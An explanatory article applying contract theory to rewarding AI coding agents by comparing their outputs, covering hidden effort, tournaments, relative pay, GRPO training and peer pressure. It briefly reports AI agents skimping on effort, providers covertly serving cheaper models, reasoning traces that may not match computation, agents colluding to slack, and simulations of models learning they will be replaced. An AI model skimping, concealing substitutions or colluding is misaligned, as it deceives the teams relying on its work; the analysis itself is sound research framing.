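# Rewarding AI agents by comparing their outputs

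## What does it mean to reward AI agents by comparing their outputs?

Rewarding AI agents by comparison means basing each agent's reward partly on how its output compares with other agents' output on the same or similar work. The idea comes from the economics of employment, where an employer often sees results but not the care behind them. In a typical case with AI, a software team gives the same bug ticket to two coding agents, which are programs built on language models that can read, change and run a codebase. Each agent returns a patch. The team can see which patch is shorter and whether both pass the existing tests, but it cannot easily see how hard each agent looked for ways its own patch might fail.

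Teams already work like this. GitHub's *Pick your agent*, which announces a feature for running several companies' agents in one place, invites developers to assign more than one agent to a task and see how Copilot, Claude and Codex solve it differently. The agents submit their results as draft pull requests, which are proposed changes that a person reviews before they enter the codebase.

### What the principal cannot see

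Economists call the party that sets the task and the reward the principal, and the party that does the work the agent. Here the principal is the team, and the agent is the AI system or, if the team pays for the work, the company that provides the system. Effort means anything that improves the output but is a burden to the agent and hidden from the principal. Because effort is hidden, the agent has an incentive to supply too little of it, or the wrong kind. Economists call this incentive moral hazard.

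For an AI agent, effort can mean computation, such as how long a model reasons before it answers, or checking, such as writing and running tests. For a provider, it can also mean the choice of model, since the provider may answer the request with a cheaper model under the same name.

The tests in a patch are a poor guide to whether the agent checked that patch. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests from five coding agents. Of those that changed testable code, 49.6% also changed tests. For the merged Python pull requests that included test changes, the researchers ran the test suite with and without the agent's contribution. The agent's tests reached new lines that the existing tests had missed in only 22.5% of cases. Most of the other pull requests added tests that ran code other than the lines the agent had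 just written. An agent may also run checks that leave no trace in the patch.

Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, found that pull requests with tests tend to be larger and take longer to complete, but reviewers merge them at largely similar rates. If an agent is rewarded for merges, writing tests therefore seems to add work and bring little extra reward. This descriptive finding shows that agents have an incentive to skip tests, but not that any agent responds to it.

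Reading an agent's logs gives the principal some of the information it lacks, but not all of it. According to IT Brief, a trade publication, GitHub's activity logs make agents' output traceable. But Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that a fully informed principal would have to go through every tool call, retrieved document and reasoning trace, and that a model's written reasoning may not match the computation that produced its answer. If reading the record takes longer than doing the task, there is no point in delegating it. A language model that supervises other models is also limited by its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), which cannot hold everything its sub-agents saw. Realistically, effort is difficult to observe, and the theory simplifies this by treating effort as invisible.

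The provider's choice of model is even harder to see. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a provider that bills for an advertised model but answers a fraction of requests with a cheaper one. No single response reveals the swap, so a team with one patch cannot detect it. An auditor with many responses has a fair chance. Over 200 requests, the paper's proposed statistical test detected a 10% substitution with a probability of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings, with a false alarm rate of at most 0.069 on all 26 plain honest services. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) notes that intermediaries reselling access to models have a direct reason to substitute, because running costs differ between models. It also cites measurements of deceptive model claims "at a meaningful scale" among unofficial services.

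### Payment, training score, stated incentive

People use the word "reward" for three things in this field, and a result about one does not automatically hold for the others.

Paying an AI provider can change which model the company runs, how much computation it allots by default, and what it trains its models for. The money affects a model's work on a task only through such choices. Its effect depends largely on what the payment is tied to. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) observe in *Teaming Up with AI* that payment per token (the unit of text providers usually bill by) can favour wordy agents, and that a flat subscription can favour cheaper, lower-quality work. They argue for paying by outcome, such as a sum for each successful hire in recruitment.

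A training score is a number that a training procedure computes for an output and uses to adjust the model's weights, so that similar outputs become more or less likely. This changes the model's behaviour without requiring any payment, and the change lasts after the scoring stops.

A developer can also write an incentive into the prompt, such as a promised bonus for the better patch. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the promise can only draw out behaviour that training already made possible. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen say that AI agents' responsiveness to incentives is less clear than people's and depends on training and fine-tuning.

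Any of these channels can involve a comparison. The team can pay only the provider whose patch it merges, a laboratory can give the better patch a higher training score, or both agents can be told in the prompt that one patch will be thrown away.

### Would an AI agent not simply do its best?

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that incentive design suits AI agents. Human agents cause harm when they put their own interests first, but he argues that AI agents "lack competence, not motivation". A customer-service agent that misstates a company's policy in an unfamiliar situation does so because it cannot do better, so a bonus would not help. He also cites the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who note that robots need not care about money and will maximise whatever their makers program them to maximise. Following the philosopher Matthew Oliver, Kolt warns that programming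 an agent to care about its own resources would create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to solve.

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen reply that the self-interest is the provider's. A for-profit company earns what it charges minus what the work costs it, and the agents it supplies are likely to reflect that trade-off, either by design or through training. Their example is a decline in the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on complex engineering tasks. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, attributed the decline to a change that let the model determine how long to think and to a new effort setting that defaulted to a middle level. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen take this as preliminary evidence that agents behave as if they maximised money.

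This is one anecdote, and the changes also aimed to shorten waiting times. The profit motive also fits subscribers better than customers who pay by the token, because less thinking reduces the revenue from those customers too. But the example shows that moral hazard can arise without the model wanting anything, since the company set the level of a costly input and this affected the output its customers received.

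Rauba and colleagues make the bolder reply that the economist's assumption of a maximising agent may fit language-model agents better than it fits people, because developers train these agents to optimise objective functions. This seems right only to the extent that the training objective resembles the reward on offer, which it may not. Much of their evidence that agents acquire their own goals comes from simulations in which a model learns that it is about to be replaced. That evidence is relevant to deception but has little bearing on whether an agent skimps on testing.

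Kolt's objection is strongest against incentives written into a prompt, and against any incentive on a task that is beyond the agent's ability. It is weak against payments to providers, who care about money. In training, competence and motivation are harder to separate, because a score changes both what a model can do and what it tends to do. Even for a finished model, more computation can sometimes solve a problem that a quick attempt gets wrong, so some apparent incompetence is actually too little effort. Kolt was also writing just after OpenAI released Operator, its first agent, in January 2025. As agents fail less often through inability, lack of effort should account for a larger share of their failures.

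### A model of hidden effort

The standard model comes from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who had human agents in mind. *Scalable Principal-Agent Contract Design via Gradient-Based Optimization* (Galanti, Bookseller and Ray, 2025) sets it out as a benchmark for an algorithm that searches for good contracts, but does not test it on AI agents. The result below is therefore about any agent with the preferences the model assumes, and this section applies it to AI.

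Let agent i produce output

y_i = e_i + η + ε_i

where e_i is its effort and output is in units of value to the principal. The common shock η moves every agent's output together. It has mean zero and variance τ², and might stand for a badly written ticket that misleads both coding agents. The agent's own noise ε_i has mean zero and variance σ², and might stand for a lucky guess about which file to open first. Effort costs the agent c·e²/2, so each further unit costs more than the one before. Pay is a fixed sum plus a share of measured output:

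w_i = s + b·y_i

The number b is the incentive slope, the amount by which the reward rises when the agent's own measured output rises by one unit.

Now take a single agent and leave out the common shock. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution and the agent dislikes risk to a constant degree r, so that it values uncertain pay at the average minus r/2 times the variance. Its pay has variance b²·σ². The agent's payoff is then

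s + b·e − c·e²/2 − r·b²·σ²/2

One more unit of effort earns the agent b and costs it c·e, so the agent chooses e = b/c. Raising the slope b therefore increases effort. The fixed sum has no effect on effort and is included so that the agent accepts the task.

The principal does not mind risk, and sets s just high enough that the agent does as well as it would elsewhere. In doing so it pays for the agent's effort and also compensates the agent for bearing risk. Apart from a constant, the principal is left with

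e − c·e²/2 − r·b²·σ²/2

Putting in e = b/c gives b/c − b²/(2c) − r·b²·σ²/2. The best slope is where the derivative with respect to b is zero, that is, where 1/c − b/c − r·b·σ² = 0. Solving for b,

b = 1/(1 + r·c·σ²)

For example, suppose r, c and σ² all equal 1 and the agent can earn nothing elsewhere. The best slope is then 1/2, the agent supplies effort of 1/2, and the principal gains 1/4. If the principal could observe effort, it would gain 1/2. A slope of 1 would double the agent's effort, but compensating the agent for risk would cancel the entire gain. If the noise variance falls to 1/4, the best slope rises to 0.8 and the gain to 0.4. A less noisy measure of effort therefore helps because it lets the principal use a steeper slope. Comparing agents can reduce noise when they face a common shock, which adds τ² to the variance each agent bears, because subtracting peers' output can remove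 some of that added variance.

The meaning of r is less obvious for an AI agent. A small provider that depends on a few large outcome-based contracts may well be risk-averse in the ordinary sense. A large provider handles so many tickets that luck on any single one hardly matters, so its r should be close to zero. For a trained model, r is at best an analogy. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the expected score regardless of its variance, but a noisy score does slow learning, and r could loosely represent that slowdown. The fixed sum s also serves little purpose in training, because a model cannot turn the job down.

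If r is zero, the formula gives b = 1 however noisy the output is. The provider keeps the full value of its work, and the principal gains through a negative s. In the example above, the provider would pay 1/2 up front for the right to work on the ticket. Hidden effort then causes no loss, but few customers could sell their tickets this way.

Under limited liability, the principal can withhold a reward but cannot make the agent pay. This is a second explanation for why hidden effort is costly, and it holds even when nobody minds risk. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, give an example that is easy to apply to the ticket. The agent can do nothing, which costs nothing and produces no value. It can spend 1 and produce a value of 1 or 7 with equal chance, which might represent writing a patch without testing it. Or it can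 spend 2 to test the patch as well, and produce 7 with probability 5/6 and 1 otherwise.

The best contract for the principal pays 3 when the value is 7 and nothing otherwise. An agent that tests expects to be paid 2.5 and spends 2, while one that skips the tests expects 1.5 and spends 1, so either way the agent keeps 0.5. If the principal paid any less, the agent would skip the tests. Testing creates a net value of 4, of which the principal gets 3.5. The principal could recover the agent's 0.5 by charging an entry fee, but limited liability rules that out.

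In this example, the best linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of the value, would leave the principal with only 3, so linear contracts are not always optimal. There is still a decent argument for them. Dütting and colleagues report a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll that a linear contract gives the best worst-case guarantee when the principal knows only some of the actions open to the agent. A principal who hires an AI agent will rarely know every shortcut available to it.

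### Forms of comparison

With two or more agents, the principal can base rewards on a comparison signal, which is any measure built from several agents' outputs. This signal can replace or supplement each agent's own output. Ranking orders the outputs from best to worst and ties each agent's reward to its place. A scheme that bases rewards on rank alone is called a tournament. Relative performance evaluation rewards each agent for its output minus some share of its peers' output. An agreement reward goes to an agent whose answer matches another agent's, which works better for a question with one right answer than for a software patch. In pairwise judgement, a person or another model picks the better of two outputs without having to say how good either is.

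## When does comparing outputs improve the reward?

Comparing outputs improves a reward when a peer's output helps the principal separate an agent's effort from its luck. For example, if two coding agents both return weak patches for the same ticket, the ticket may well be the cause, but that is less likely if one of the patches is excellent. Economists worked out when this reasoning should affect human workers' pay. Only the results on training scores below come from work on language models.

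### The informativeness principle

Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), explains the informativeness principle. An additional signal should affect an agent's reward only if it provides information about the agent's action beyond what the principal already observes. If it does, the best contract gives it some weight, however noisy it is.

The reasoning resembles a statistical test. Suppose an agent can test its patch or skip the tests. The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability if the agent tests divided by its probability if the agent doesn't. Holmström shows that the best contract pays more for results with a higher ratio, because bonuses for those results give the agent more reason to test. A second signal should change the contract only if it changes the ratio.

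His example of a useless signal is the amount of damage in a burglary insurance claim. If a householder can take precautions against a break-in but cannot affect how much damage a burglar does, only the break-in itself is evidence about the precautions. So the householder should pay a fixed deductible after any break-in, and the insurer should cover the rest.

When two agents work separately, one agent's output helps to show how much of the other's was luck, because it reflects luck that they shared. It contains no direct evidence of the other's effort. Using it seems to break the accountants' rule that people should answer only for what they control, since no agent controls its peer. Holmström replies that an agent's own output already depends on things outside its control, and that a correlated measure can filter some of them out. His *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1981) concludes that "Competition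 per se is worthless," meaning that in this theory rivalry does not itself motivate agents.

### Subtracting part of a peer's output

Take the earlier model of hidden effort, with two equal agents who both face the common shock η. Agent 1's reward is now

w_1 = s + b·(y_1 − k·y_2)

where k is the share of the peer's output that the principal subtracts. Agent 1 cannot change y_2, so it still chooses effort e = b/c. At a given slope b, the share k has no effect on effort and changes only the risk that the agent bears.

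Let V = τ² + σ² be the variance of each agent's output. The two outputs have only the common shock in common, so the correlation between them is ρ = τ²/V, and

variance of (y_1 − k·y_2) = V·(1 + k² − 2·k·ρ)

The derivative with respect to k is V·(2k − 2ρ), which is zero at k = ρ. The best weight on the peer's output is therefore the correlation itself. With this weight, a variance of V·(1 − ρ²) remains, and the best slope becomes

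b = 1/(1 + r·c·V·(1 − ρ²))

For example, if r, c, τ² and σ² all equal 1, then V = 2 and ρ = 1/2. If the principal ignores the peer, the agent bears a variance of 2 and the best slope is 0.33. If the principal subtracts half the peer's output, the variance falls to 1.5 and the best slope rises to 0.40. The principal's gain from each agent rises from 0.17 to 0.20. The fixed sum s must also rise to offset what the agent expects to lose through the subtraction.

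The improvement is modest because the peer's output is an imperfect measure of the shock, and subtracting it also brings the peer's own luck into the agent's reward. With k = 1 the common shock disappears, but the variances of the two agents' separate luck add up to 2, which is no better than ignoring the peer. Subtracting all of a single peer's output beats ignoring it only if ρ is above 1/2.

If the agents' noise is independent, τ² and ρ are zero, and so is the best weight. Subtracting any of another agent's output would only add that agent's noise to the reward. Two coding agents that work on unrelated tickets in different codebases are roughly in this position. If almost all the noise is shared, ρ approaches 1, comparison removes nearly all the variance from the reward, and the principal can use a slope close to 1.

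*Further Topics in Moral Hazard* (Rasmusen, 2005) retells an example by economist Joseph Farrell in which the gain at this extreme is very large. A manager must choose between two production techniques, each of which has a 0.1 probability of being cheap. The manager can pick blindly or investigate both, which takes effort. To make a risk-averse manager investigate, the firm has to pay about 22,000 if costs turn out low and 0.33 if they don't. The expected cost is 4,185, whereas a wage of 1 would be enough to keep the manager from leaving. If a rival firm's manager is in the same situation, the firm can instead pay a flat 2.72 and threaten its manager with a ruinous punishment if the rival finds a cheap technique and its own manager does not.

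The example works only if the same techniques are cheap at both firms. Otherwise, a diligent manager could be punished for bad luck. It also relies on a punishment that limited liability would rule out.

### Comparison when nobody minds risk

A large provider's r is close to zero, so the best slope is close to 1 with or without comparison. Comparison can still save the principal money under limited liability, as Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024) show in *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, a survey of how to reward several agents.

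In the model, each agent either succeeds or fails. Suppose a patch passes review with probability 0.8 if the agent tests it and 0.4 otherwise, and testing costs the agent 1. If the team bases the reward only on the agent's own patch, it must pay 2.5 for a pass to make testing worthwhile, because testing raises the chance of a pass by 0.4. The agent then expects to receive 2 and keeps 1 after the cost of testing.

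Now suppose the two agents' patches tend to pass or fail together because they come from the same ticket, and the team pays an agent a bonus only when its patch passes and its peer's fails. When both agents test, each has a 0.12 chance of earning the bonus (0.16 if the outcomes were independent). An agent that skips the tests while its peer tests has a 0.04 chance (0.08 if independent). Testing raises the chance by 0.08, so the bonus must be 12.5 to make testing worthwhile. An agent that tests then has an expected bonus of only 0.12 × 12.5 = 1.5, so it keeps 0.5 instead of 1.

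The saving comes from a higher likelihood ratio. An agent that tests is twice as likely to pass as one that doesn't, but three times as likely to pass while its peer fails. If the two agents' results were independent, the second ratio would also be two (0.16 against 0.08), and the comparison would save nothing. The drawback is a lumpier reward, since the agent now receives a large bonus about one time in eight, which could trouble a small provider.

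### Competition or joint rewards

A peer's success should raise an agent's reward when their outputs are negatively correlated. The best weight k is then negative, so the principal should add part of the peer's output to the agent's reward. This could happen when two agents share a fixed amount of computation, so that one runs short when the other happens to use a lot. Rewarding them jointly reduces the effect of this luck on each agent's reward.

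According to Fleckinger and colleagues, joint rewards are also cheaper when one agent's effort helps the other succeed, because the peer's success is then evidence that the agent worked. For example, if two coding agents build parts of the same feature, good documentation of one part makes the other easier to get right. In such cases the best contract pays only when both succeed, so the team doesn't need to know who did what. Competition is cheaper when an agent's effort reduces its peer's chance of success, as when two retailers sell the same product to the same customers.

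The survey's models are about firms and their workers, but extending them to AI agents suggests comparing agents that attempt the same ticket separately and rewarding agents jointly if they divide up a project.

Competition also helps when quality is a matter of opinion. A customer who pays by outcome can save money by claiming that the work fell short. Promising a fixed prize to one of two providers removes this incentive, because the customer pays the same amount whoever wins. However, agents that can watch each other's effort or strike side deals may slack together under relative pay, which is a reason to reward them jointly instead.

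Holmström warns against filtering out shocks that the agent should respond to. If a firm removed the whole effect of oil prices from its executives' pay, it would distort their investment decisions. Comparing two coding agents' outputs could similarly weaken each agent's incentive to ask the team about an unclear ticket. If one agent asks, both read the answer, and both outputs improve equally, the agent that asked gets credit for only a share 1 − k of its own improvement.

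### Tournaments

*Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1979) analyses tournaments, which pay by rank alone. Lazear and Rosen considered workers who invest in skill before the contest, which fits a provider deciding how much to spend on its model. The same mathematics also covers effort on a task.

The principal promises W_1 to the agent with the higher output and W_2 to the other. Agent 1 wins if e_1 − e_2 is greater than ε_2 − ε_1. The common shock drops out, since it adds the same amount to both outputs. Let g(0) be the probability density of ε_2 − ε_1 at zero, which measures how likely a near tie is. When the agents supply equal effort, one more unit of effort raises an agent's chance of winning at the rate g(0). Each agent therefore adds effort until

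(W_1 − W_2)·g(0) = c·e

Only the gap between the prizes affects effort, while their level determines whether agents want to enter. More luck makes near ties rarer and g(0) smaller, so the principal needs a larger gap to get the same effort.

If the noise is normal and σ² and c equal 1, g(0) is about 0.28. An effort of 1, which the principal would choose if it could observe effort, then requires a prize gap of 3.54. That effort costs each agent 0.5, so the agents break even on average if the winner receives 2.27 and the loser pays 1.27. Under limited liability, the lowest possible prize is zero, so the winner must get 3.54, and each agent expects to receive 1.77 for effort that costs it 0.5.

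Lazear and Rosen prove that when agents do not mind risk and can make payments, a tournament produces the same effort as the best payment per unit of output. The choice then depends on the cost of measurement. Their examples are salespeople, whose output is easy to count, and executives, whose output is not. A reviewer can often say which of two patches is better without being able to put a value on either, so coding agents should also be easier to reward by comparison.

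A rank leaves out the margin of victory and gives the peer's luck full weight. The table compares the agent's risk, measured by the variance of the reward, under four schemes. In all four, σ² and c equal 1, the noise is normal, and the principal sets the scheme to produce an effort of 1.

| Variance of the common shock (τ²) | Own output only | Best share of the peer's output subtracted | All of the peer's output subtracted | Rank only |
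|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3.14 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.14 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.8 | 2 | 3.14 |

On these figures, ranking is less risky than ignoring the peer only when the variance of the common shock is more than about 2.1 times that of each agent's own noise. This assumes the agent cares only about the average and variance of its reward. The threshold above depends on the exact form of risk aversion, since Lazear and Rosen find that a tournament can be the better contract for risk-averse workers in very risky activities, even though their model has no common shock.

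A tournament can also be better when output is measured poorly. Fleckinger and colleagues suppose that the principal sometimes records two failures as two successes, as a team might if its tests missed the same bug in both patches. A principal that pays each agent for its own success would then pay for both failures. A tournament treats the patches as tied whether they are recorded as two failures or two successes, and picks the winner at random.

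With the success probabilities and correlation used above, a tournament needs a prize of 5 and leaves each agent with 1.5 after costs, compared with 1 when the team pays for the agent's own passes and measures them correctly. The tournament is cheaper only if the team mistakes more than 71% of joint failures for joint successes. Few teams would tolerate tests that bad, so in this example bad measurement is a weak argument for ranking. A better argument is that the team can set the prize without estimating the correlation, because the prize depends only on the cost of effort and on how much effort improves the chance of success.

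All of this assumes that the agents are equally capable and cannot sabotage each other's work. The incentives change when one agent is weaker.

### Group-relative scoring in training

Developers already use comparison on a large scale when they train language models to reason. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) examine in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. For each question, the training procedure samples a group of answers from the model and scores each one, typically 1 if right and 0 if wrong. It then subtracts the group's mean score:

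A_i = R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)

Here R_i is the score of answer i, G is the size of the group, and A_i is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If two of eight answers to a hard question are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If six of eight answers to an easy question are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.25 and each wrong one −0.75.

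A_i can be rewritten as (1 − 1/G) times the difference between R_i and the average score of the other answers. Apart from the scaling factor, this is relative performance evaluation with the peers' average output subtracted in full. The parallel with pay holds for difficulty, because a hard question lowers every score in the group, as the common shock η lowers every agent's output, and the subtraction removes this effect. Averaging over several peers also reduces the effect of their luck. Liu and colleagues note that the usual alternative, training a second model to predict the score, takes a lot of computation.

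The parallel fails because all the attempts come from the same model with the same weights, so no separate agent loses when one attempt wins. Comparison produces more effort in the economic model because it allows a steeper slope. In training, subtracting the average of other independent attempts makes each update less noisy without changing the average direction of learning. That is useful, but it isn't evidence that separate AI agents would work harder if a principal compared them.

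If every attempt at a question is equally careless and gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. But the attempts are random samples, so occasionally one is more careful than the rest and earns a higher score, and training reinforces it. Separate agents that had settled on low effort might not vary in this way.

Even with difficulty removed, training can still treat hard and easy questions differently. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines groups that contain at least one right and one wrong answer, since only these affect the model. Suppose the model gets a question right 10% of the time and the group size is eight. About 43% of groups then contain no right answer. In the usable groups, the average success rate is about 18%, so a right answer looks less exceptional than it is. If the true rate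 is below 1 in 8, every usable group overstates it, because a single right answer puts the group's mean at 1/8. On easy questions, usable groups understate the success rate on average, so wrong answers get too small a penalty.

This does not show that mean subtraction sends training in the wrong direction overall. Yang and colleagues say that the group mean is unbiased across all groups, and the unusable groups would have contributed nothing anyway. Their proposed correction uses a running estimate of the model's ability to give hard questions more weight, and it improved results on five mathematical benchmarks. But the extra weight might also have helped for reasons unrelated to the bias.

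GRPO introduces other biases after the subtraction. It divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, and Liu and colleagues point out that this gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. In a group of eight answers, a question answered correctly once gets about one and a half times the weight of a question answered correctly four times. Yang and colleagues prove that the division does not remove the distortion they found.

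GRPO also averages over the length of each answer, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Liu and colleagues argue that this teaches models to give longer wrong answers. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a simpler fine-tuning method also produced longer outputs when it trained on wrong answers as well as right ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is minor in GRPO because right and wrong answers roughly balance within each step, but finds it more pronounced in a variant called GSPO.

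Comparing answers probably doesn't cause the length bias. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in popular implementations of PPO, an older algorithm that does not need to compare answers within a group. Their version of GRPO drops both divisions but still subtracts the mean. This version kept wrong answers from growing steadily longer while maintaining reasoning performance.

### Comparison when the reward is a reputation

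An agent may also work hard without a contract that rewards it, because good results now bring better-paid work later. Economists call this motive career concerns. It applies much more to an AI provider that wants future customers than to a model working on a single task.

Yildirim (2026), in *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns*, studies how a principal should rate several agents with this motive. Each agent's output is the sum of its talent, its effort and luck. Nobody knows the agents' talents, but they are correlated, as would be plausible for two providers that build on the same base model. The market later pays each agent according to its estimate of that agent's talent.

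High output from a peer has two opposite effects. It suggests that the talent the peer shares with the agent is high, which raises the market's estimate of the agent's talent. But it also means that talent explains more of the agent's output, so less of that output is evidence of effort.

For example, suppose talent and luck are normal with variance 1, and the correlation between two agents' talents is 1/2. If customers see only the agent's own output, each extra unit raises their estimate of its talent by 0.5. If they see both outputs, each extra unit of the agent's own output raises the estimate by 0.47, and each extra unit of the peer's output raises it by 0.13. The agent can influence only its own output, so showing customers both outputs weakens its incentive to work.

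This is consistent with the informativeness principle. A principal that writes a contract can decide to subtract a peer's output, while one that only issues ratings decides what customers see and leaves them to draw their own conclusions. Yildirim notes that without career concerns, unknown talent would be another shock, and the principal should compare agents in the usual way.

When each agent's customers see only that agent's rating, the best rating depends on how well output reveals talent. The rating should count the peer's output against the agent if talent varies more than luck, and in the agent's favour if luck varies more. In the example above, the two vary equally, so the best rating ignores the peer. Luck that the agents share shifts the best rating towards subtracting the peer's output, as it does in a contract.

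If everyone sees all the ratings, no agent works harder than under the best confidential ratings, and some may work less. The principal therefore prefers confidential ratings, while agents prefer public ones because they expect the same pay for less effort. A public AI leaderboard is close to the public case, so under this model it would motivate providers less than well-designed private ratings. But in the model, ratings matter only for the effort they produce. It leaves out the main reason customers look at leaderboards, which is to choose the better provider.

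## What does peer pressure change in a model of hidden effort?

Peer pressure gives an agent a reason to work that the principal does not have to pay for directly. In the models discussed so far, an agent cared only about its own reward and effort, and a peer's output mattered only as information about luck. People also care what their colleagues think of them, and economists have added this to models of hidden effort in several ways. These models are about people, so applying them to AI agents takes care.

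### Free-riding in teams

Peer pressure is supposed to solve a problem that arises when nobody can tell who did what. For example, two coding agents may build a feature together, and the team sees only how well the finished feature works. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmström proved that if agents divide up exactly what they produce, no division leads them all to put in the efficient effort, meaning the effort that maximises output minus everyone's costs.

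To deter an agent from cutting its effort slightly, its pay must fall by at least as much as it saves. At the efficient level of effort, that saving equals the lost output. But the shortfall could have come from any of the n agents, so everyone's pay must fall by that amount, for a total of n times the lost output. A team that divides up exactly what it produces can cut total pay only by the lost output.

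Suppose two agents produce e_1 + e_2 and split the output equally, and each agent's effort e lowers its payoff by e²/2. The efficient effort is 1 each. Each agent receives only half of what it adds, so it chooses 1/2 and gets a payoff of 0.375, instead of the 0.5 it would get if both chose 1. With n agents, effort falls to 1/n.

Holmström's remedy is to have a principal keep the output if it falls short of a target. In the example, the principal could pay each agent 0.6 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. If its peer supplies 1, an agent gains 0.1 by also supplying 1, breaks even by doing nothing, and loses by supplying any amount in between. But if each agent expects the other to do nothing, its best response is to do nothing too.

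Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, adds that such a scheme does not generally produce efficient effort when agents dislike risk. He describes a "massacre" contract, which punishes all agents but one when output is low. Among contracts that divide the whole output, the massacre contract can achieve efficiency in the widest range of cases.

### Pressure as part of the payoff

Kandel and Lazear (1992), in *Peer Pressure and Partnerships*, asked how partnerships and profit sharing could motivate anyone despite free-riding. They added a pressure term P to each agent's payoff:

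payoff of agent i = output/n − C(e_i) − P

C is the cost of effort. P is a loss that can depend on the agent's own effort e_i, its peers' efforts, and what the peers do to monitor or punish it. Pressure raises effort only if ∂P/∂e_i is negative, meaning that working a little harder reduces the loss. The size of P doesn't matter for this. For example, a colleague who is unpleasant to everyone, no matter how hard the others work, increases P without giving anyone a reason to work harder.

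In the two-agent example, suppose peer pressure lowers agent 1's payoff by γ·(e_2 − e_1) and agent 2's by γ·(e_1 − e_2), so an agent feels bad when it falls behind and proud when it gets ahead. One more unit of effort now raises an agent's payoff by 1/2 through the shared output and by γ through reduced pressure, so each agent supplies 1/2 + γ. If γ is 1/2, both supply the efficient effort of 1. Neither loses anything from the pressure, because their efforts are equal.

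The effect of peer pressure depends on how the agents feel about being ahead or behind. If they dislike falling behind but take no pride in being ahead, any common effort between 1/2 and 1 can persist. Low effort can persist because neither agent is behind when both skimp. If they dislike being ahead as well as behind, in proportion to the square of the difference, the pressure has no effect on two equal agents and effort stays at 1/2.

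Peers also need a reason to apply pressure. When agents share output, one agent's slacking reduces the others' earnings, but in a tournament it helps them, because a rival's weak patch makes them more likely to win the prize. Comparing agents could therefore remove the pressure that sharing creates, or even turn it into pressure to slack. The earlier formulas leave out this drawback of comparison.

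### Guilt and shame

Kandel and Lazear distinguish guilt, which is internal, from shame, which depends on other people. An agent that feels guilty about skipping tests will feel that way even if nobody finds out, but shame works only if peers can observe the agent's effort. They may well be able to, since effort hidden from the principal can be obvious to a coworker. Shame then lets the principal benefit from what the peers know without having to collect that information.

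If the peers can see only outputs, the pressure also punishes bad luck. Suppose an agent loses γ for each unit its output falls behind its peer's and gains γ for each unit it gets ahead. Its payoff then contains γ·(y_i − y_j), which is relative performance evaluation. This kind of pressure gives the principal nothing new, because the principal could have written the same term into the contract. It can also cancel the term by lowering the slope on the agent's own output by γ and paying the agent γ for each unit of the peer's output.

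Pressure based on effort does, because it motivates the agent without exposing it to luck. In the earlier model of a risk-averse agent with pay s + b·y_i, adding a loss of γ·(e_j − e_i) raises effort to (b + γ)/c. For γ up to 1, the best slope becomes

b = (1 − γ)/(1 + r·c·σ²)

If r, c and σ² all equal 1 and γ is 1/2, the best slope falls from 1/2 to 1/4. Effort rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the principal's gain from each agent rises from 0.25 to 0.44. Peer pressure replaces part of the incentive that the slope provides, so the agent bears less risk.

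### When more effort leaves agents worse off

More effort need not mean more welfare, because pressure itself makes agents worse off. Suppose the two agents who split their output now compare themselves with a fixed norm of 1.5 and lose 0.5 for each unit by which they fall short. Each agent still supplies the efficient effort of 1, but it misses the norm by 0.5 and so loses 0.25. Output is double what it was without pressure, but each agent's payoff falls from 0.375 to 0.25.

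Pressure can also do harm when nobody falls behind. If the agents compare themselves with each other and γ is greater than 1, each supplies more than 1.5 units of effort, which is so much that they would be better off free-riding.

If agents can leave, the principal has to compensate them for the pressure through the fixed sum s, so it has a reason to care about the pressure they feel. Under limited liability, the agents may keep less instead. In the earlier example where testing doubled a patch's chance of passing review, the team had to pay 2.5 for a pass and the agent kept 1 on average. If the agent also feels guilt equivalent to a loss of 0.4 when it skips the tests, a payment of 1.5 is enough. The agent then tests, feels no guilt and keeps 0.2 on average, and the team gains the 0.8 that the agent no longer keeps.

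### When a colleague's effort changes the cost of one's own

Claveria-Mayol, Milán and Oviedo-Dávila (2026), in *Incentive Contracts and Peer Effects in the Workplace*, put peers into the cost of effort, which becomes

e_i²/2 − λ·e_i·Σ_j g_ij·e_j

Here g_ij measures how much colleague j influences agent i, and λ is the overall strength of peer effects. The firm sees only total output and pays each agent a fixed sum plus a slope b_i times that output. The agent's best effort is

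e_i = b_i + λ·Σ_j g_ij·e_j

A steeper slope for one agent therefore also raises the effort of everyone that agent influences, directly or indirectly. For example, suppose agent 1 influences agent 2 but not the reverse, with λ = 1/2, g_21 = 1 and r·σ² = 1. Without peer effects, both slopes would be 0.5. With peer effects, agent 1's best slope rises to 0.86 while agent 2's stays at 0.5. Agent 2 still works harder, with an effort of 0.93 compared with agent 1's 0.86, because it responds to agent 1's effort as well as to its own pay.

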